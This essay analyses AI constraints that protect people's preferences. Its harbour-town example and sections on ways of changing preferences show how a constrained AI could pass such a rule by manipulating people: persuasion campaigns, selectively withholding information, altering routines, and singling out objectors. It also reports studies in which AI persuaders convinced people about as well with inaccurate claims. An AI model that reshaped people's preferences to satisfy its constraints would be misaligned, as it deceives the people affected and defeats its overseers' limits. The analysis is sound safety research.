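# Constraints that protect people's preferences, and the loophole of changing those preferences

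## What it means to protect preferences instead of circumstances

A preservation constraint limits what an artificial intelligence (AI) may do while pursuing its goal by requiring that some feature of the existing world not become worse. A circumstances-level constraint protects facts about people's lives, such as their homes, their work or the institutions they live under. A preference-level constraint lets those circumstances change as long as people are no worse off by their own preferences.

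The difference between protecting preferences and protecting circumstances matters most for an AI powerful enough to rebuild a town or reorganise an economy. Nearly everything such an AI does changes somebody's circumstances, and people would welcome many of the changes. A constraint that protects preferences allows those changes, but it has a loophole. Instead of giving people what they want, the AI can meet the constraint by changing what they want until they accept what they get.

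*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the dominant view in AI alignment research, that an AI aligned with a person acts to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. Under a preference-level constraint, the AI instead pursues some other goal, such as its owner's profit, and people's preferences only set the minimum acceptable result.

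### Constraints and goals

A goal ranks the available actions from worse to better, and an agent that pursues it looks for the best one. A constraint divides actions into permitted and forbidden ones, and the agent uses the goal to choose among the permitted ones. If G is the goal and C is the set of permitted actions, the agent picks the action a in C with the largest G(a).

The philosopher Robert Nozick built his theory of rights on this distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates it with a case in which W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can prevent this only by killing B. A would kill B if A's goal were to minimise killings, but under a constraint against killing, A must leave B alone even though X, Y and Z then die.

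Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, makes the same distinction in its January 2026 document on how Claude should behave. The document lists a few "hard constraints", which restrict the actions Claude may consider. Claude must never assist an attack with biological weapons, but the constraint does not require Claude to prevent such attacks, so Claude can always comply by refusing to act. For the sake of predictability, Anthropic accepts the awkward consequence that Claude should not undermine human oversight even to stop someone else's far more dangerous attack.

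Most technical work on preserving the existing world uses something looser than a constraint. Researchers on "side effects", the unintended changes an AI causes while doing its task, usually subtract a penalty from the AI's reward. The AI then maximises G(a) − λ·d, where d measures how far the world has departed from some baseline state and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A large enough gain can therefore outweigh any finite amount of damage. λ is also hard to set. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes environments that change so much that almost any action makes the world diverge from the baseline. In such environments, a high λ keeps the AI from acting at all, while a lower λ lets it act but may allow harm if d does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

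### Why protecting circumstances protects too much

A strict constraint on circumstances has the same problem as d. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) objects that the usual baselines "do not consider human preferences and may penalize all side effects". If the constraint protects homes as they are, an AI that replaces a leaking roof violates it, even when everyone who lives there would welcome the repair.

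A designer could answer by describing the protected circumstances more coarsely. The constraint might require a sound roof but not particular tiles. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* reports similar advice from earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein, who warned against describing the world to an AI in overly fine detail. But the designer has to decide which details to drop, and would drop the tiles because the residents care about having a sound roof and hardly care which tiles it has. A coarse description is therefore an advance guess at what people prefer, and it will go wrong where the designer has guessed badly or where nobody thought of a possible substitute.

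Protecting circumstances does have one advantage, which is that whether a parliament still sits doesn't depend on what people have come to think of parliaments. Anthropic asks Claude to try, in general, to preserve functioning societal structures and democratic institutions because they support collective discussion and self-government. The hard constraints cover only the most flagrant seizures of power, and Claude is meant to weigh the rest against other considerations. This is sensible because an absolute ban on changing institutions would block needed reform as well as subversion.

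### Nobody worse off

A preference-level constraint permits any substitute that people do not rank below what they had. It is close to the Pareto principle in economics. Miller (1998), in *Pareto principle*, gives the standard definition of an improvement as a change that leaves at least one person better off and no one worse off. His example is a basket of fruit that a group has shared out. If some members can swap fruit so that they enjoy their share more and nobody enjoys theirs less, the principle favours the swap. Kaplow (2008), in *Pareto Principle and Competing Principles*, states the principle in terms of rankings, saying that if all individuals prefer one regime to another, society should too.

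The preference-level constraint keeps the Pareto principle's condition that no one is worse off. It does not require any of the affected people to gain, so the benefit may go entirely to the AI or its owner. It also inherits the principle's bias towards the status quo. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Pareto principle* notes that one person's veto is enough to stop a change from counting as an improvement. In a town of ten thousand, one resident who ranks a plan slightly below the present arrangement can block it, however much the others would gain. A preference-level constraint is more permissive than a circumstances-level one, but it may still permit very little when people disagree.

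A constraint that protects preferences instead of circumstances also gives up the requirement of consent. Lawyers distinguish two ways of protecting a claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to Nozick. Under a property rule, nobody may take over a thing without its owner's agreement, even if they pay. Under a liability rule, others may decide what happens to it without asking, as long as they compensate the owner for the loss of welfare. A preference-level constraint resembles a liability rule, because the AI may demolish a house without asking if the replacement leaves the owner no worse off. Nozick himself worried that such a system uses people as means, and the encyclopedia states the objection that compensation may make up for the loss but does not undo the wrong of using someone. A rule against net losses also does not protect people from interference that benefits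 them against their will.

One can reply that people also have preferences about how changes happen. An owner who minds being bypassed may prefer a better house they agreed to over their old house, but prefer the old house over a better one imposed on them. The constraint then forbids imposing the better house. This reply works only for owners who mind being bypassed, because the constraint gives other owners no right to be asked.

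All of this takes people's preferences as given. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) examines a classical theorem that does the same. Under certain conditions, such as convex preferences and production, a competitive market can reach any Pareto-efficient allocation after someone redistributes the initial endowments. The theorem assumes a stable standard of welfare, and the paper points out that advanced AI systems may alter people's preferences through persuasion, manipulation or training. A constraint that people be "no worse off by their own preferences" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which preferences count.

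### An illustration: the harbour town

Suppose an AI manages the redevelopment of a town's waterfront. It can keep the harbour (H), move it to an equally good site (M), replace it with offices (O) or replace it with a park (P).

How the residents value these outcomes depends on their preference state θ, which is everything about a person at a given time that determines how they rank outcomes. The notation follows *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024), which uses θ for a person's "cognitive state", including beliefs and emotions. For simplicity, all residents share the same values.

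| Outcome | Gain to the AI | Residents today (θ₀) | Residents after a campaign (θ₁) | Residents after an unprompted change of mind (θ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H: harbour kept | 0 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| M: harbour moved | 20 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| O: offices | 50 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| P: park | 30 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The campaign that produces θ₁ costs the AI 5, which comes off its gain. The state θ₂ arises without any effort by the AI.

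In this example, the residents are as they are today, and the constraint compares the other outcomes with the baseline, H. A circumstances-level constraint that protects the existing harbour rules out M, O and P, since each of them removes the harbour from its site, so the AI must choose H and gains nothing. A preference-level constraint under θ₀ still rules out the offices and the park, which the residents value at 4, against 10 for the harbour. But it permits M, which they also value at 10, so the AI moves the harbour and gains 20.

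The residents lose nothing in the move by their present ranking. The stricter constraint would have left the AI 20 worse off without preventing a loss to anyone. If the AI's gain counts as somebody's benefit, for instance because it passes to the owner, the move is also a Pareto improvement.

### The ranking test and the level test

In the harbour town under θ₀, "no worse off" has only one plausible meaning, but it has two once preferences can differ between the old situation and the new one. Let u(x, θ) be how well outcome x satisfies a person in preference state θ, and let b be the baseline outcome.

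The ranking test requires that the person does not prefer the baseline to the new outcome:

u(x, θ) ≥ u(b, θ)

The level test requires that the new outcome satisfies the person's preferences at least as well as the baseline satisfied the preferences they had before. If θ is the earlier state and θ′ the later one, this is:

u(x, θ′) ≥ u(b, θ)

Only the level test has to compare satisfaction across preference states, because the state θ changes from one side of that test to the other. The ranking test uses the same θ on both sides.

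The ranking test and the level test can disagree in either direction. Suppose a tenant moves from a flat to a house and her tastes change with the move. The flat used to give her a satisfaction of 6. The house now gives her 5, and the flat would now give her 2. The move passes the ranking test because, with her present tastes, she would not go back, but it fails the level test because she is less satisfied than she used to be. If the house instead gave her 7 and the flat would now give her 9, the move would pass the level test because she is more satisfied than before, but it would fail the ranking test because she would rather go back.

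The level test also requires comparing utility levels across the two states, and there may be no fact about how they compare. A utility function is a numerical record of a person's ranking, and in the standard theory one can stretch or shift its scale without changing what it records. In the case above, the tenant's later scores are 5 for the house and 2 for the flat, and doubling the scale makes them 10 and 4. The ranking test gives the same result, but the level test, which failed because 5 is less than 6, now passes because 10 is more than 6. Using the level test therefore requires a common scale for the two states, which the tenant's choices within each state do not provide.

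Carroll and colleagues liken combining one person's preferences over time to combining the preferences of different people. Pareto judgements avoid comparisons between people, and the ranking test similarly avoids comparisons between a person's states. When people save or diet, they ordinarily use a single set of preferences to weigh a sacrifice now against a benefit later, so these cases don't show how to compare states with different preferences. John Rawls argued that different people are far more separate from one another than the phases of a single life, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, but his argument is about who may fairly bear a burden and doesn't provide a common scale for these comparisons.

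Carroll and colleagues model a person's valuations as reward functions and use both kinds of comparison. Their "real-time reward" scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, then adds up the scores over time. This sum needs a common scale, as the level test does. They also call a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, unambiguously desirable if its expected reward is at least as high as that of doing nothing under every set of preferences θ the person could come to have. This is a ranking test repeated for each preference state, so it never compares a number from one state with a number from another.

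The inequality in the ranking test assumes that the person can compare the two outcomes, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that human preferences are often incomplete. A resident may have no view on whether a park is better or worse than a harbour. She then does not prefer the harbour, so the test as stated in words permits the park. The test therefore protects people less when their preferences are less settled.

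### Two dates in one constraint

"No worse off than before, by their own preferences" involves two dates. One is the date of the baseline outcome that the AI's result has to match, and the other is the date of the preferences used to compare the two outcomes. These dates can differ. For example, a town could judge a plan against the waterfront of ten years ago by its residents' current preferences, or against today's waterfront by the preferences they had ten years ago.

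Research on side effects has dealt mainly with the baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Krakovna and colleagues, compares three candidates:

- the starting state, which is the world as it was when the AI began to operate
- the inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be now if the AI had never acted
- the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be now if the AI had done nothing at its latest step

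The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it holds the AI responsible for changes it did not cause. If a baker retires and closes his shop, the AI has a reason to keep the shop open. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. This baseline also turns the constraint back into something like a goal, because an AI that does nothing may violate it. With the inaction baseline, doing nothing always passes the ranking test, since the AI's result and the baseline are the same.

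The inaction baseline also has a defect. *Low impact agency* (2023) explains that it gives an AI that has already made a large change a reason to reverse it, however much harm the reversal does. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise version, which avoids penalising a single action several times. But each comparison then starts from a world the AI has already altered, so a loss from an earlier step can go uncounted. Another possible baseline, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes to a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, is the performance one could expect from an agent that always hands its decisions to a human.

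None of these choices settles whether to use a person's earlier or later preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. The baseline on any view is an evening without fast food. Whether the order leaves her worse off than that depends on whether we use the preferences she had when she made the rule or the ones she has when she is hungry.

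On the fixed reading, whether an action meets the constraint depends on the preferences people held at a chosen reference time. On the tracking reading, it depends on their preferences at the moment of judgement. If the reference time is Alice's first request, the fixed reading forbids the order and the tracking reading permits it. Carroll and colleagues study the same choice for goals. Their "initial reward" scores every later moment by θ₀, while real-time reward scores each moment by the θ of that moment. The fixed reading can leave people bound to views they have given up, while the tracking reading gives an AI a reason to try to change people's views.

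## How changing preferences satisfies the constraint

Under the tracking reading, an AI can meet a preference-level constraint by reshaping, which means causing people's preferences to change. In the harbour town, the constraint rules out the offices under the residents' present preferences (θ₀), so the AI has to settle for moving the harbour and gaining 20. It can get round this in three steps:

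1. It runs the campaign, at a cost of 5, and the residents' preferences change from θ₀ to θ₁.
2. It applies the ranking test using the preferences the residents now hold. They value the offices at 10 and the harbour at 3. Since they no longer prefer the harbour, the test permits the offices.
3. It builds the offices and gains 50, which leaves 45 after the cost of the campaign.

The AI ends up with 45 instead of 20, and every step passes the ranking test. The residents still have their harbour while the campaign runs, and by the time the AI removes it, they prefer the offices. The fixed reading, with today as its reference time, would have blocked the plan, because under θ₀ the offices are worth 4 and the harbour 10.

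The campaign makes the residents like the offices more and the harbour less, but lowering their opinion of the harbour can be enough to pass the ranking test. They value the park at 4 both before and after the campaign. The park fails the test under θ₀, when the harbour is worth 10 to them, and passes under θ₁, when the harbour is worth 3. An AI can therefore pass the test by lowering people's opinion of what they have, without making them like the replacement any better.

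The level test prevents this, because it compares the residents' later satisfaction with the 10 they got from the harbour before the campaign. The park fails at 4, and the offices just pass at 10. But after the campaign the harbour also fails, because it now gives the residents only 3. If the AI has to pass the test when work on the waterfront ends, it must then build the offices, the only option that brings the residents back up to 10.

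### When reshaping pays

Let V(θ) be the largest gain the AI can get from an outcome that passes the test when people are in state θ, and let c be the cost of moving them from θ₀ to θ₁. Reshaping pays when

V(θ₁) − c > V(θ₀)

or, rearranged, when c < V(θ₁) − V(θ₀). The cost has to be lower than the extra gain that the new preferences unlock. In the harbour town V(θ₁) is 50 and V(θ₀) is 20, so the AI will run a campaign that costs anything less than 30.

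The AI also loses 30 because of the constraint, since without it the AI would build the offices and gain 50. A stricter constraint therefore gives it a stronger reason to change the residents' preferences. If the town had no second site for a harbour, the AI's best permitted plan would be to leave the waterfront alone and gain nothing, so changing the residents' minds would be worth up to 50. If the residents already accepted a plan that gained the AI 45, a campaign that reduced its gain by 5 would leave it no better off.

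The campaign can be worth running even if it is unlikely to work. Suppose it succeeds with probability p, and that if it fails, the residents' preferences stay the same and the AI moves the harbour after all. The AI's expected gain is 50p + 20(1 − p) − c, which is more than 20 when c < 30p. If running the campaign reduces the AI's gain by 5, any chance of success above one in six is enough.

The AI in this example picks the plan with the largest gain among those that satisfy the constraint. Some of those plans begin with a campaign to change people's preferences, so the AI can end up manipulating people without having that as a goal. It must be able to influence people and predict the result, and how well real systems can do this is an empirical question.

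### Smaller changes, aimed at those who object

An AI whose goal is to maximise people's satisfaction can also have a reason to change their preferences, but it would change them differently.

The constrained AI only has to get the residents to stop preferring the harbour. Under θ₀ the harbour is 6 points ahead of the offices, and the AI could close the gap by bringing both to 7. The campaign in the example does more than close the gap. The AI would choose a milder campaign if it cost less, because once the offices pass the test, the AI gains nothing from making the residents any happier with them.

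An AI that maximises satisfaction has no such stopping point, since a stronger satisfied preference always scores higher. Yet it might leave some preferences alone that the constrained AI would change. If the values in the table are the only ones possible, it has no reason to run the campaign, because the residents already get 10 from the harbour and would get no more than 10 from the offices. It would try to change their preferences if it could make them value either one at 20.

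The satisfaction maximiser can raise its score by changing anyone, including people who are content, but the constrained AI has no reason to change residents who already accept its plan. If twelve people in a town of ten thousand object to the offices, it needs to change only those twelve, which may take fewer resources and attract less notice than a campaign aimed at the whole town. The rule that nobody may be worse off gives each of the twelve a veto, which is why the AI benefits from changing them. But the veto also protects the others if winning over one of the twelve would take too many resources, because that person's objection keeps the offices out.

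### Ways of changing a preference

The campaign stands for any means of changing people's preferences so that the constraint no longer blocks the AI. The most direct is persuasion. The AI might advertise the offices or talk to residents one at a time about what they would gain. Some of its arguments may be good, and a resident may be glad to learn that the offices would include a clinic. But the constraint doesn't distinguish good arguments from tricks, because it depends only on the ranking people end up with.

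An AI that controls information can change how residents rank the harbour and the offices without changing their underlying wishes, because a preference state includes beliefs. If the AI runs the town's planning office, it could publish every report of flooding at the quay and leave out the figures on fishing income.

It could also alter how people live. Suppose it cuts the ferry service and moves the fish market inland, so that fewer residents have a reason to visit the waterfront. After some years they may care less about the harbour, even though nobody has argued with them about it.

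Finally, the AI could remove the preference altogether. The ranking test only requires that a person not prefer the baseline, so the AI doesn't need to make anyone like the offices. A resident who has stopped caring about the waterfront passes, and so does one who has become too confused to compare the options. Under the level test, the result depends on how one measures satisfaction. If satisfied preferences add to a person's score, removing the wish for a harbour loses the 10 points it used to provide. But on the view that the philosopher Christoph Fehige calls antifrustrationism, only frustrated preferences affect the score, and they lower it. Someone with no preference then scores as well as someone with a satisfied one, so removal passes.

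### Zinke's two ways to satisfy a preference

Alexandra Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, finds the same loophole in preference utilitarianism, the theory that an action is morally good if and only if it maximises overall preference satisfaction. She defines a preference as satisfied exactly when what the person prefers is the case, even if the person never learns of it. Someone can therefore satisfy a preference either by changing the facts to fit what people want or by changing what people want to fit the facts. If Ann has a banana and prefers an apple, somebody could give her an apple or make her prefer the banana. If Ben is starving, somebody could give him food or make him want to die. Preference utilitarians usually have the apple and the food in mind, but under their theory only the total amount of satisfaction matters, not how anyone produces it.

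Zinke thinks that changing a preference is sometimes right. She gives the example of a teenage daughter who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents can't make the wish come true, so if they want her preferences to be satisfied, they should interest her in something else, such as painting, sport or punk music. Preferences can also conflict, as when one half of a couple wants to honeymoon by the sea and the other in the mountains, but they can't afford both and are determined to go together. No trip will satisfy both of them unless at least one changes their preference, so a friend who wants both to be satisfied should try to bring about that change.

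The pop star example is appealing partly because the parents' methods are mild. Introducing their daughter to painting leaves her free to go on singing, and one could approve of that while objecting to a pill that erased her ambition overnight. But Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, gives a case that doesn't depend on mild methods. A man badly wants to be taller and can't change his height. He would plausibly be better off if he came to want the height he has.

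If only satisfaction counts, however, there is no reason to stop at hopeless and conflicting wishes. Zinke points out that we could maximise satisfaction by deleting every unsatisfied preference and then creating the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, we should make Ann long for it to be even. Zinke's "preference adjustment machine" does this to anyone who plugs into it. Plugging everybody in would produce the most total satisfaction possible for the people who exist, so the theory implies that we have a duty to plug in ourselves and everyone else. Zinke finds this counterintuitive, even if the machine can only alter existing preferences, not add new ones. She offers no further argument to readers who don't mind the machine, and says the rest of her paper will not interest them.

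She suggests a Preference Principle to keep the pop star case while rejecting the machine. It requires satisfying people's actual preferences first and changing them only when satisfying them is impossible, for instance because they are highly unrealistic or contradict each other. She defines actual preferences as those that people hold for their own sake and would keep after careful, informed thought.

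Applied to the AI in the harbour town, this principle would forbid the campaign, because the AI can satisfy the residents by keeping the harbour or moving it. But the exception for impossible cases would apply often. In a town of ten thousand, some people's preferences will almost always conflict, and the principle doesn't settle whose should change. For the honeymoon, Zinke allows changing either partner's preferences or both. An AI with something to gain would change the preferences that conflict with its goals. A powerful AI can also make a preference impossible to satisfy. If it sold the second site and let the harbour silt up, the residents' wish for a harbour would be as hopeless as the daughter's wish to be a pop star.

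Zinke worries instead that preference utilitarians cannot justify the principle. The reasons for putting actual preferences first concern autonomy, personal identity or being the author of one's own preferences, and preference utilitarianism gives these no value of their own. She fears that most variants of the principle have the same problem. The designer of an AI doesn't have to be a preference utilitarian and can add the principle to the constraint. But the constraint then protects people's authority over their preferences as well as the satisfaction of those preferences, and the designer has to decide how much weight to give that authority.

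Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, looks for a principled objection to a similar device, which uses neurosurgery to make people want everything that happens. He adds that its users would lose all motivation to act. He considers judging a change of desire by the desires the person had before it, but this would imply that hardly anyone should have given up their childhood wishes. Judging the change by the person's later desires would support using the machine, because the easiest desires to satisfy are those the world already satisfies. He proposes instead that satisfying a desire benefits a person more when its object is more desirable, so someone who comes out of the machine wanting the world's injustices gains little from having that desire satisfied.

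Forrester accepts that this departs from the view that people's own desires are the only standard of what is good for them. To apply his answer in the harbour town, an AI would need a view about what the residents ought to want from their waterfront. A preference-level constraint was supposed to make such a view unnecessary.

### Parfit's addictive drug

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, by St. Jules, quotes an example of a less sweeping intervention from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Somebody injects you with an addictive drug, and from then on you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire isn't unpleasant at first, but it becomes very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour. You will always have ample supplies, and the injections give you neither pleasure nor pain. You would have preferred not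 to become an addict, and you regret it ever after. But on a theory that adds up people's fulfilled desires and subtracts their unfulfilled ones, the injection has made your life go better, because every morning you fulfil a desire stronger than your regret, and these fulfilled desires add up over many mornings.

The preference adjustment machine removes people's objections, whereas Parfit's drug leaves the addict's objection in place and outweighs it with satisfied desires. The drug therefore passes a level test that adds up satisfied desires. It fails a ranking test that compares whole lives with and without the addiction, because the addict regrets the addiction and would prefer the life without it. To pass the ranking test, the person giving the drug would have to remove the regret too.

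One could also reply that the addict's morning desire is of the wrong kind. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. If only genuine attraction counts, an addict who isn't attracted to the injections gets no benefit from them. This reply would not cover the residents of the harbour town, because a successful campaign could leave them genuinely attracted to the offices.

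### Preferences about one's own preferences

A resident may want to keep the harbour and also want nobody to talk her out of wanting it. The second wish is a higher-order preference, a preference about her own preferences. If the AI changes her mind about the harbour, it frustrates that wish, and she may be worse off on balance if the wish is strong enough. Such preferences might then close the loophole without any addition to the constraint.

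Zinke replies that one can change the higher-order preference first. Once the AI has removed the resident's wish not to be talked round, she no longer objects to it changing her mind about the harbour. If a further preference protects that wish, the AI starts with the further preference. If the hierarchy has no top, Zinke suggests changing all the relevant preferences at once. Zinke admits that this is demanding in practice but sets the difficulty aside, because she is asking what would be good, not what anyone can be expected to do.

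Higher-order preferences make reshaping harder, which lowers a constrained AI's payoff from it but doesn't rule it out. Suppose removing the resident's wish not to be talked round lowers the AI's payoff by 10, on top of 5 for the campaign. The AI still gains 50 − 15 = 35, more than the 20 it would get from moving the harbour. The wish protects the harbour only if removing it lowers the payoff by 25 or more.

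The reply also depends on judging each step separately. When the AI removes the resident's wish not to be persuaded, she still wants the harbour and still has it, and she may have no preference about keeping that wish for its own sake. But if she could judge the whole plan at the start, she would see that it ends with the AI changing her mind about the harbour, which is what she wanted to prevent.

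Zinke allows an exception for preferences that refer to themselves. Someone might prefer that nobody interfere with this very preference, or with any of her preferences, including this one. Such a preference has no level in the hierarchy, and nobody can change it without violating it. These preferences may be more common than they sound, since a person who doesn't want anyone tampering with her mind probably doesn't want anyone tampering with that wish either. But Zinke argues that they don't necessarily stop a utilitarian, because satisfying all the person's other preferences may outweigh violating this one. Whether they stop a constrained AI depends on when it applies the constraint. If the AI checks before it acts, and the resident feels strongly enough, the constraint rules out even the first step. If it checks only afterwards, she no longer has the preference, and her new ranking contains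 no objection.

Yu uses preferences of this kind, among others, to defend the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. In an example by the philosopher Dale Dorsey, Faith is an air force pilot who can either take her final tests and become an astronaut, or take a pill that will make her want to stay a pilot. In Yu's version, the new desire would be exactly as strong as the old one, so the theory seems to imply that the two options are equally good for her. Yu argues that Faith probably has other, hidden desires. She may want to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, to avoid artificial changes to her mind, or to lead a meaningful life.

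In Yu's example, the desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5 and one hidden desire has a strength of 3. Becoming an astronaut satisfies both, for a total of 8. The pill satisfies the new desire and frustrates the hidden one, for a total of 5 − 3 = 2. Yu then imagines a pill that also creates a counter-desire, such as a wish to be rid of the old ambition. If the counter-desire is as strong as the hidden desire, the pill scores 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, which is still less than 8. If it is twice as strong, the pill scores 5 − 3 + 6 = 8. Yu accepts that the two options are then equally in Faith's self-interest, although self-respect may still be a reason to become an astronaut. If the counter-desire were any stronger, the pill would score higher. An AI that could choose the strength of the desires it creates could therefore outweigh any hidden desire.

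Yu also observes that people usually don't mind coming to love classical music because their friends play it, but would be uneasy if a drug had caused the change. If that is right, a wish not to be changed artificially gives little protection against an AI that changes people's preferences through ordinary conversation and habit.

### Whether replacing a desire harms anyone

If replacing a desire with an equally well satisfied one harms nobody, an AI that runs the campaign has only found an easier way to comply with the constraint. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* distinguishes two versions of the theory that welfare consists in getting what one wants. In the first, the thing a person wants is good for that person, while in the second, the good is the combined state of wanting something and having it. Residents who exchange a satisfied desire for the harbour for an equally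 strong and satisfied desire for offices have lost nothing on the second version, but on the first they have lost something that was good for them, even if they have gained something else.

John Rawls objected that people who cared only about overall satisfaction would have to be ready to abandon their attachments and loyalties whenever doing so was likely to increase it. Brian Barry (1989), in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change*, replied that Rawls had misread the value of satisfying desires. Barry argues that it is good to satisfy the wants a person actually has, but that we have no reason to create new desires just so that they can be satisfied. He mentions a film in which a failed songwriter makes a pact with the Devil for success. The Devil puts him into the body of a rock star and gives somebody else his old life, including his house and his wife. The songwriter complains that this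 is not what he bargained for, and Barry agrees, because the songwriter wanted his own life with hit songs.

Robert Goodin's *Actual Preferences, Actual People* (1991) responded to Barry in the same journal, *Utilitas*. Goodin finds it unattractive to maximise want-satisfaction as such, because this treats wants as if they had moral claims of their own, apart from the people who have them. He thinks utilitarians should care about how people's lives go, which includes whether their projects are fulfilled as well as whether their desires are satisfied. If a campaign makes a fisherman lose interest in the harbour business he has spent thirty years building up, one can still ask whether his life has gone better or worse as a result.

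Barry's position is now called a preference-affecting view. The name comes from person-affecting views in population ethics, which favour making people happy but are neutral about creating happy people. St. Jules defends a preference-affecting view with a case adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. Arneson is happily married and devoted to his friends, to philosophy and to mountain biking. A pill would replace all these attachments with a passion for reading about science, which would satisfy him even more. St. Jules holds that if Arneson prefers not to take the pill, taking it would be worse for him. People often misjudge their own interests by neglecting what they will want later, but Arneson doesn't make this mistake by refusing, because without the pill he will never have the desires it would have given him.

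Others might say that the two lives are not comparable. Arneson wrote that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. St. Jules objects that we would then have no reason to prevent the accident. A compromise would count new desires but let them justify the change only if their benefit exceeded some threshold. St. Jules rejects this too, because it still imposes something on people that they don't want. A threshold would also protect people poorly against an AI that could make the new desires arbitrarily strong.

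Complete neutrality about new desires is hard to accept, however. Yu imagines someone who wants Japanese food and has never tried Burmese food, but would love it if she did. She seems to have a reason to try it, even though she doesn't yet have the desire that the meal would satisfy. A defender of the preference-affecting view could say that she was already disposed to enjoy Burmese food, so the meal reveals a preference instead of creating one. But an AI could likewise claim that its campaign revealed preferences the residents already had.

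A preference-affecting view must also account for desires that someone has already created. After the campaign, the residents want offices, and a harbour they no longer care about does them little good. A builder who had no part in the campaign would seem to benefit them by building the offices. One proposal is that an agent should disregard a desire only if the agent's present choice determines whether it will exist. The AI would then have to ignore θ₁ when deciding whether to run the campaign, but the builder could take it into account.

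Under this proposal, what is good for the residents oddly depends on who is making the decision. The proposal also leaves the loophole open to an AI that acts in two stages. First, the AI runs the campaign, which takes away nothing the residents want at the time, since the harbour is still there. When the AI later decides whether to build the offices, the residents will have their new preferences whatever it chooses, so it may rely on them just as the builder would.

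## Evidence that AI systems change what people want

The harbour example depended on three assumptions: that a cheap campaign could reverse the residents' ranking of the harbour and the offices, that the new ranking would last until the AI had to pass the test, and that the AI would find this way of meeting the constraint without anyone telling it to.

Experiments on AI persuasion rarely measure preferences between outcomes directly, though the ranking test depends only on those preferences. Most measure stated attitudes, meaning how far people say they agree with a policy or claim. Others measure beliefs about facts, or behaviour such as signing a petition. These measures may not match a person's preferences. A resident can believe that the quay floods, agree in a survey that the waterfront needs renewal, sign a petition for renewal, and still prefer the harbour to the offices.

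### Attitudes after one conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four randomised experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers told the AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to persuade by giving information.

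The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved participants towards the proposal, compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues sent 7 days ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
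| Returning debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions only | About 13 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They still did worse than the AI, whose advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across both humans and AI, persuaders who made more claims had larger effects.

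Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their conversation partner was making things up. An AI with the goal of building offices may therefore be able to persuade people to want them by making a long case, even if the case is weak.

For a constrained AI, the average shift matters less than how many objectors it persuades. Among participants who opposed the proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. That rate could decide an election, but it is far too low if everyone has a veto. If each of twelve objectors had an independent 48% chance of being persuaded, the chance of persuading all twelve would be about 1 in 6,700. The AI could go back to those who still objected, but Hackenburg and colleagues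 leave open whether repeated conversations add to the effect.

The cost of a campaign is hard to estimate from these experiments. An AI would probably be cheaper than the canvassers, whom the researchers paid £140 an hour, because it can hold many conversations at once. But the researchers also paid participants about £12 an hour, and they doubt that it would be easy to get people to talk for so long without pay. The main cost of a real campaign might therefore be getting residents' attention.

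### How long the changes last

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants to rate the same proposals again, and 2,782 did so. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They had not registered the follow-up in advance, but people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human.

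Some changes in belief also outlast the conversation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average. The effect lasted at least two months.

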